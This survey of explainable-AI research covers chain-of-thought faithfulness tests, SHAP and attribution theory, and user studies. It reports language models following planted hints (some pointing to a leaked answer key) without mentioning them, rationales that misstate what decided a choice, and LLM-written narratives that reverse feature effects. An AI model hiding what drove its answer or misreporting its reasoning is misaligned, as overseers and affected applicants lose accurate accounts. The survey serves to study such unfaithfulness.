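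Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Young's explanations for the gap are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the new test counted more kinds of acknowledgement.

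The choice of judge also matters. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase or panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
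| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace counted as acknowledging the professor under the second method, but only about half did under the first. The traces that counted only under the second method presumably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on different grounds. A reader of such a trace could at least suspect that the professor influenced the answer, so calling it simply unfaithful seems harsh.

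All of Young's text hints were wrong, and models may treat helpful ones differently. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Most users see the answer but not the trace, and hints appear less often in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with each hint. When the model followed the hint, the words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The larger gpt-oss model followed hints 819 times, and none of those answers contained the words.

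The true gap may be smaller, because the word lists include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in any discussion of a science question. A trace of several thousand words is more likely to contain them by chance than a short answer is. The prompt also asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so not mentioning the professor wasn't necessarily misleading. Still, anyone who read only the answers would have missed most of the hints' influence.

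Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to produce long reasoning traces were more faithful, but not perfectly so.

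### Changed inputs

Another test is to change an input that, according to the explanation, decided the output. If the explanation is that an applicant was rejected for missed payments, the researcher removes the missed payments and runs the model again. A switch to approval supports the explanation. If the model still rejects the applicant, the explanation may be wrong, or the applicant's low balance may have been enough for a rejection by itself.

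The reverse test gives a clearer result. If the rationale never mentions the applicant's age, changing only the age should not change the answer. If the answer does change, the rationale omitted a factor that affected it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.2's explanation didn't fit its choices. In a moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and the stated principle can't explain the swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

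A test's result depends on how researchers change the model's input. Some earlier tests inserted random words, which can produce inputs that no real user would write. Others changed one concept at a time and so missed factors that matter only in combination. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records, which may reveal little about how a model answers for real patients.

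### Edited traces

Because a trace comes before the answer, researchers can alter it and let the model continue. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. The researcher changes 68 to 78. If the model now answers 418, it was using the written steps. If it still answers 408, it may not have used the steps, or it may have used them and corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

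In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording the text. According to Young's *Lie to Me*, how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially by task. Later work suggests that the end of a trace often matters least. Young's second paper cites a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues, in which text after the first 70–85% of the trace had less and less effect on the answer. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that the models often settled on an answer early and then kept generating reasoning.

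*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests of explanations that compare one output with another measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, and don't observe how it works inside. Studies of internal activity partly address this objection.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models follow hints less often. In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, though those hints were unusually explicit. Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as a faithful explanation should, rather than testing what it omits.

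In their test, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient, the answer and the record of a similar patient, and predicts what the first model will answer for that one. It then predicts again after reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

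NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 percentage points needed to reach 100%, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics datasets. They mostly paired real records that differed in one or two features, to keep the changes realistic. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

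Scores fell short of 100% partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

Explanations might help only because any sensible account of the answer would help. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example). Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but the replacement explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though they came from a model with no inside access to the original.

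The benefit also varied, with average scores of 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on moral dilemmas. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation.

These results are consistent with the hint tests. A rationale that correctly lists income, balance and missed payments can improve predictions for most applicants but omit the unusual factor that decided a particular applicant's case. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

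### Sound arguments and unreadable traces

These tests don't measure whether an explanation is a good argument. A model might take the answer to a maths problem from a leaked answer key and then write a correct proof. The proof is unfaithful because the model didn't use it to reach the answer, but a reader who checks each line is right to accept the result. A good argument is less useful to an applicant who has been refused a loan. The argument that low savings make a borrower risky may be sound, but she needs to know whether her savings were the reason for the refusal.

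A faithful explanation can also be useless to its reader. A complete record of the model's arithmetic would match the computation exactly, but nobody could read it. Even a trace in words can be hard to follow. Young notes in the second paper that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without first imitating worked examples, mixed languages in its traces. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated traces and their summaries as the least helpful explanations of how the model reached its answer.

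### Errors in narratives built on SHAP

SHAP narratives are easier to check because researchers know exactly which numbers the language model received. Their accuracy matters because readers may well absorb their content. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes an earlier experiment in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from narratives than from raw SHAP output.

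In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models write narratives to 100 people in each of four datasets, all of whom had received unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs or education. Each narrative had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims, and the researchers compared them with the original numbers. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct.

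| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Rank in importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Errors of direction are the most serious, since they can lead an applicant to believe that something counted against her when it counted in her favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the typical error a "plausible falsehood". In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account helped applicants, but it sounds like a drawback, and GPT-4o mini described it as one every time. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Partly because more women than men had that much experience, the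 narratives got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

Sometimes all three features favoured the person, so none of them explained the bad news. In these cases, two of Mistral's language models described strengths as weaknesses. They told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

An earlier paper, *How good is my story?* (2024), gave language models SHAP tables with altered numbers. The models often described what one would normally expect instead of what the table contained, especially when the table showed past failures improving a student's chances. A language model that does this looks accurate as long as the prediction model behaves as expected, but it misreports surprising values. Those are the values a loan officer most needs to see, because they may be a sign that the prediction model has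 gone wrong.

Checking and rewriting narratives removes most errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives from a DeepSeek model, chosen as the worst of four runs. About 30 contained at least one error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims from each narrative, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the narratives that failed. After two rounds, 3 still failed. With more detailed instructions on how to fix each error, 8 or 9 still failed. Some of these failures may have been false alarms, because the extraction step sometimes misread correct narratives.

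The comparison assumes that the SHAP values describe the prediction model correctly. It also covers only values, directions and ranks, while a narrative usually adds reasons. GPT-4o mini, for instance, explained its reversed account of work experience by writing that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". A SHAP table contains no such reasons, so comparing the narrative with the table can't show whether the reasons are true.

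## What can be proved about the limits of explanations

Two programs can compute Shapley values correctly and still produce different tables for the same prediction, although the checks on SHAP narratives treat the SHAP table as the correct answer. Researchers have also proved that an attribution can leave users to guess how the model treats cases close to their own. Another proof shows that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction gives an ideal user making a decision no new information about the truth.

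### Two correct attributions for one prediction

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a simple model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two always match. In a bank's records, x₁ might be whether an applicant has ever missed a payment, and x₂ whether she has ever paid a late fee. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂.

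For an applicant with a 1 in both columns, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the attribution must divide the remaining 0.5 between the two features. The split depends on how the software estimates the model's output when given only x₂ = 1. Under the marginal definition, it fills in x₁ from past applicants chosen at random, half of whom have x₁ = 1. Under the conditional definition, it uses only past applicants with x₂ = 1, all of whom have x₁ = 1.

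| Features known | Output, marginal | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Contribution of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal definition on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so one input's effect is measured by setting it and leaving the others alone, as in an experiment. Late fees may be correlated with missed payments, but typing a 1 into the late-fee column doesn't change the missed-payment column. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal values are the right definition.

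The marginal definition has a different problem, described in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). It runs the model on applicants who can't exist, such as one with a late fee but no missed payment, and nothing in the training data determined how the model should treat them. The conditional definition avoids this, but it needs a second model of how the features are related, and it credits features that the first model doesn't use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses body mass index but not weight. Weight still gets credit, because knowing someone's weight narrows down their body mass index. An auditor may want this, because if a lender's model doesn't use ethnicity but does use a postcode that reveals it, a conditional attribution can reveal the connection.

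*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal values for explaining the model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. The marginal definition seems the better fit for a US refusal letter, because it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. The choice matters only when features are dependent, as income, savings and debts usually are. Disagreement isn't limited to SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

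### Identical trees with opposite attributions

Path-dependent SHAP is harder to defend. This fast method weights each branch of a tree by its share of the training cases and is, according to Wettenstein and colleagues, the most widely used version of SHAP for tree models.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, constructed two trees that give every case the same output but receive different explanations from path-dependent SHAP. Both trees use two features, each low or high, and output 10 if the features match and −5 if they differ. Of 2,500 training cases, 500 are low on both features, 250 are low on only the first, 250 are low on only the second, and 1,500 are high on both. Tree A splits on the first feature and then the second, and tree B does the reverse. For a case that is low on both, path-dependent SHAP gives the first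 feature +4.25 in tree A and −1.25 in tree B.

When the software is given only that the first feature is low, it follows the "low" branch in tree A, which holds 750 training cases, and averages their outputs: (500 × 10 − 250 × 5) / 750 = 5. Tree B splits first on the other feature, whose value is missing, so the software weights the two branches using all 2,500 cases: (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5. The first result is a conditional average and the second is a marginal one, so the order of the splits determines which definition the software applies to which feature. Applying either definition throughout gives the first feature 1.5 in both trees.

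Path-dependent SHAP can give different attributions for two tree models that make identical predictions. A bank using it could retrain its model, get the same predictions for everyone, and start giving an applicant a different reason. Marginal and conditional attributions never differ between such trees, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). Liu and colleagues proved that more data doesn't remove this discrepancy in path-dependent SHAP, although it matters little when features are uncorrelated.

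### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the bank and its customers agree on one definition. An applicant with $4,000 in her account sees that her balance adds 25 points to her predicted risk. Will saving another $1,000 help?

Two models use only the balance. A quarter of past applicants had $1,000 and the rest had $20,000, so both models predict an average risk of 20%.

| Balance | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
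|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 65% | 5% |
| $3,000 | 55% | 35% |
| $4,000 (the applicant) | 45% | 45% |
| $5,000 | 35% | 55% |
| $20,000 | 5% | 25% |

Both models give her balance an attribution of 45 − 20 = 25 points. Saving $1,000 lowers her risk by 10 points under model A and raises it by 10 under model B, but she can't tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear here if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients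 adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways the model might respond as feature j varies within a distance δ of the applicant's value, such as "risk falls" and "risk rises". F₀ and F₁ are the sets of models that behave in these ways. A user applies some rule h, which takes the attribution Φ(f) and returns the probability of answering "g₁". The rule's worst-case success rates are

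$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_0}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\Phi(f))$$

and the theorem is that, for every rule,

$$\text{Spec}(h)+\text{Sens}(h)\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin.

Most of the proof is in the table, where models A and B have the same attribution. A rule that answers "rises" with probability t is therefore right about B with probability t and about A with probability 1 − t. These probabilities sum to 1. The proof extends to other cases by considering models that ignore every feature except one. Linearity and completeness then force that feature's attribution to equal the model's prediction for the applicant minus its average prediction. Changing the model only far from the applicant can move the average, and so the attribution, to any value while leaving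 the model's behaviour near her unchanged.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference data include at least one past applicant outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also include ones that behave as g₀ or g₁ nearby and vary freely elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the user can get the right answer from attributions.

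Under these assumptions, a positive attribution doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to review entry criteria for cancer trials. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trials' measured survival benefit, but this doesn't follow from the values alone.

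The theorem concerns the worst case, and banks don't use models like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. These results show that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, but the networks were small and each test used 20 cases, so they don't settle how SHAP performs on a bank's tree model.

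A bank could also rule out model B by training its model so that a higher balance never raises the risk. The applicant would then know from this constraint, not from the 25 points, that saving can't hurt her.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. Günther and colleagues accept that attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. They propose adding "explanation cards" that give the range of cases over which an explanation stays stable, so the reader can see when it doesn't.

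Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on the inputs in question. One extra run at $5,000 would answer the applicant's question. Broader questions take more runs. To find out whether any of ten pixels in an X-ray's watermark affects the output, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too sharply. At 0.05 milliseconds a run, that takes one second.

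### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Some applicants think the bank has misjudged them and don't want to know how to qualify next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods can't show that an applicant was misjudged.

A bank's refusal can be wrong by its own standards in two ways. Either the applicant would have repaid, or her true data put her risk below the bank's limit and the model overestimated it. Explanations, even combined with common sense, can show only that there is an error somewhere near her case.

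Suppose LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to predictions for slightly altered copies of the input, indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve a loan applicant's chances. That looks like a flaw and is evidence that the model's estimates are off for some similar applicants, but its estimate for her could still be accurate. A counterfactual explanation might instead show that someone with almost identical figures would get the loan. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the other person.

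Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision, such as a loan refusal: equally well-supported models that would approve the applicant, an error in her data that changes the result, and facts missing from the model's data that outweigh its prediction. As an example of the third kind, a student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts of her essay. Disagreement between equally good models seems the weakest of the three, since it shows that the refusal was arbitrary but not that the applicant would repay.

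Data errors are the most practical ground for contesting a decision, but explanations are a poor way to find them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for this. If a bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment, a letter advising the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000 won't help her find the error. A copy of the bank's data would, and Colorado will require one from 2027.

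### What an ideal user learns

A loan officer has a different question: will this applicant repay? Let s be the true answer, x the file and ŷ the model's prediction. The explanation z is computed from x and ŷ, so anyone who knows both, and knows how the software works, can already work out z. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=\frac{p(z\mid x,\hat y,s)\,p(s\mid x,\hat y)}{p(z\mid x,\hat y)}=p(s\mid x,\hat y).$$

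The two factors involving z cancel because both equal 1, since x and ŷ determine z whether or not the applicant repays. The officer's best estimate and best decision therefore stay the same after she reads the explanation. Random sampling, as in KernelSHAP, doesn't change this, because the sampling noise is independent of repayment.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved this result, with the corollary that the prediction adds nothing either if the officer has all the information the model has. The proof assumes an ideal user who knows exactly how often applicants with each kind of file repay, and so doesn't need a model. It leaves open whether explanations help real users, but any benefit must come from the ways those users fall short of the ideal one.

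- **They don't know the model.** An officer who learns what a prediction rests on can combine this with what only she knows, as with the out-of-date balance.
- **Checking takes effort.** The file may contain everything she needs, but extracting it is slow.
- **They lack facts.** The model may use a credit record that the officer hasn't seen, and the explanation may reveal what is in it. A written rationale can also supply general knowledge that she doesn't have.

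The second of these can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose each wrong decision costs the officer 50 cents, the model is wrong in 40% of files, and a thorough check takes time worth 30 cents. Checking saves her 0.4 × 50 = 20 cents on average, so she does better to accept the prediction unchecked. In general, checking pays if

$$q \times d \times G > c,$$

where q is the chance that the model is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches, G is the gain from catching one and c is the cost of checking. An explanation that cuts the cost to 10 cents makes checking worthwhile, provided the quicker check still catches more than half of the errors. A route drawn through a maze does this. A bar chart of feature contributions may not, because the officer still has to judge whether the applicant will repay.

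Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that information that doesn't help people verify a recommendation, such as the model's overall accuracy, can still improve decisions if it leads people to make better use of what they know. Both positions are compatible with the calculation above, since a user who learns that q is high has more reason to check.

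### Benchmarks in money

When an experiment finds that explanations didn't help, the explanations may have been bad, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these cases in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

In one example, an officer's first answer differs from the model's on 100 loan files, and each correct decision earns 50 cents. The model is right on 80% of the 60 files from salaried applicants, but on only 30% of the 40 from self-employed applicants. The officer is right on the files the model gets wrong.

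| Strategy | Files on which she follows the model | Correct | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model (baseline) | All 100 | 60 | $30 |
| What the officer does | 50 salaried, 20 self-employed | 62 | $31 |
| Best choice of 70 files | 60 salaried, 10 self-employed | 72 | $36 |
| Best possible (benchmark) | 60 salaried | 76 | $38 |

The officer beats the baseline by only $1 of a possible $8. She follows the model on 70 files when 60 would be best, which costs her $2, the difference between $38 and $36. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other $5 is discrimination loss, which comes from following the model on the wrong files. Telling her how often the model is right might reduce the reliance loss, but she needs help telling the two groups apart to reduce the discrimination loss.

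The usual definition of appropriate reliance obscures this because it counts every wrong prediction accepted as overreliance and every right prediction rejected as underreliance. Even an ideal decision-maker makes 12 errors of each kind. Guo and colleagues instead define overreliance as following the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original paper attributed the disappointing results of explanations to overreliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis may exaggerate this, because its ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answer to each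 question, but Guo and colleagues report that a stricter version led to the same conclusions. The third experiment, on predicting re-arrest, didn't test explanations.

In the other experiment, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better at this than people that always accepting its answer would have beaten the participants in every condition. Even the ideal decision-maker could barely improve on that strategy, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

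Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same data to measure the effect of each explanation on accuracy. Heat maps that highlighted the words the model relied on raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the prediction alone. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlighting contains no information about the model or the review, so much of the benefit probably came from people accepting more answers from a model that was more accurate than they were.

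The same paper proposes estimating the possible gain before running a study. In an example based on hospital records, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.5, so the ideal doctor orders a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. Using each patient's data this way scored about 0.12 points more per patient than the baseline of treating everyone alike, an increase of roughly a quarter. No explanation could add more than that for a doctor who started at the baseline.

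A second estimate measures how much an explanation adds to what people's own decisions already reflect. It was close to zero for almost every type of explanation in another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, judging whether product reviews were positive. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of two. Guo and colleagues point out that a pilot study without explanations would have been enough to predict this.

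## Tests of whether users understand the model

A loan officer can learn how the bank's model behaves from an explanation, even if that explanation adds nothing for an ideal user. Researchers test whether people have learned this by giving them tasks that should be easier for someone who understands the model.

After the officer has studied the refused applicant's attribution, in which a low balance counted most, researchers can ask her to predict the model's output for another file (forward simulation) or to change an entry so that the output flips (a counterfactual test). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses "counterfactual simulation" differently, to mean predicting the output after someone else has changed the input. Researchers can also include a file that the model gets badly wrong, without telling her, and see whether she notices. Or they can quiz her on the display,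 for example by asking which feature raised the risk most. The easiest method is to have her rate her own understanding from 1 to 5.

A good score means something different on each test. The officer can answer questions about a bar chart by reading the bars, without learning anything about the next applicant. She can also predict many outputs from common sense, since almost any lending model will count missed payments against an applicant. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, forward simulation is evidence of understanding when participants have no subject knowledge or visual intuition to rely on. Participants in tests on house prices, credit or diabetes do have such knowledge. These tests therefore need a comparison group that sees no explanation, to show how well people predict from common sense alone, and some lack one.

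### Predicting a model and catching its errors

An early study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for one input and then for a slightly altered one. It treated the ability to do both tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some used a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others used one with eight. In each group, only some participants saw the model's formula along with its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference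 in behaviour came from what participants were shown.

For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

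The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million and made the model's price too high. Participants who were shown the formula could see the cause of the error, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than participants who weren't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd floor plan. When they added a note in the fourth experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

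In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels, confidence did not differ significantly.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how well people thought they understood a model. They gave non-technical users, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values for predictions of loan default. Participants used the explanations of single predictions to work out how the whole model behaved. After the researchers examined their understanding, participants were less confident that they understood the model. Psychologists call this the illusion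 of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a familiar device works until they have to explain it. Ratings of understanding collected before any test are therefore likely to be too high.

### Counterfactuals that give a range

A counterfactual usually gives one point, such as a balance of $14,000, while an interval counterfactual gives ranges, such as a balance of $13,000 to $15,000, and so covers more of the model's behaviour. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more from the ranges.

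The 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout (SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals) or none. In the first round, they saw 20 houses with the AI's predictions and explanations, and estimated the true prices. In the second, they saw 20 more houses without predictions, and guessed both the true price and the AI's prediction. After each guess, they saw the correct answers and the explanation. In the third, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, and in half of these cases the researchers hid three of the ten features.

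The table compares each group with the participants who saw no explanation. The numbers are in standard deviations, after a transformation that made the errors more evenly distributed. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Measure | SHAP scores | Single-point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating the true price, with the AI's prediction visible | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.16 (significant) |
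| Error in guessing the AI's prediction | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing the AI, all features visible | No significant difference | No significant difference | More often |
| Choosing the AI, three features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues take the first row as evidence that intervals improve understanding of the model, but that seems too generous, because participants could see the AI's prediction. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so they could reduce their error just by staying close to its prediction. Men relied on the AI less than women did and also had larger errors, which fits this interpretation. The second row reports a direct test of understanding, in which the intervals made no detectable difference, even after 20 explained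 examples and feedback on every guess.

Only the interval group differed significantly from the group without explanations. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that intervals are better than single points.

Participants relied more on the AI only when they were shown intervals and could see all ten features. When three features were hidden, every group chose the AI in most cases. The researchers never varied the AI's accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

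### Narratives and comprehension questions

The best evidence that an explanation can improve tested understanding comes from SHAP narratives. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys on XAIstories, which GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values or counterfactuals. In the fourth, 68 people took the role of bank employees and answered four questions about a credit model, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly for the first three questions and the percentage who made the same decision as the model for the last.

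| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises why the applicant got this assessment? | 83.8 | 33.8 |
| How would changes in two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Which statement matches the narrative or chart? | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant. The first was very large, but the researchers had told GPT-4 to end every narrative with a summary, and the question asked people to pick a summary. The result shows that people can find the main reasons much more easily in a paragraph than in a chart, which is useful to an applicant, but it doesn't show that they could predict the model's next decision.

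The second question comes closer to testing understanding of the model itself. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values alone don't determine how a model responds when a feature changes, so participants who answered correctly must have relied partly on common sense or GPT-4's wording. Participants also answered each question only once per format, each time about a different applicant, so one unusually difficult applicant could have shifted a whole row of results.

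Agreement with the model stayed at 44.1%. There was no reason to expect it to rise, because an officer may understand that the model refused someone for being overdrawn and still think the refusal is wrong.

Readers who remember a narrative perfectly can also believe something false about the applicant, because the narrative may contain mistakes. One sample narrative in the paper says an applicant lives in his own house, although the data lists him as renting, and calls his savings of less than 100 marks "significant".

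Participants misjudged their own speed as well. In the fourth survey, 72% said narratives helped them understand the prediction faster, but participants took about 11% longer to answer with a narrative than with a chart, though that difference was not significant.

### Ratings without a test

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) collected only ratings. They showed 128 people seven displays, including SHAP charts and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw every display twice, once on its own and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explaining how to read it. Each time, they rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction on five-point scales.

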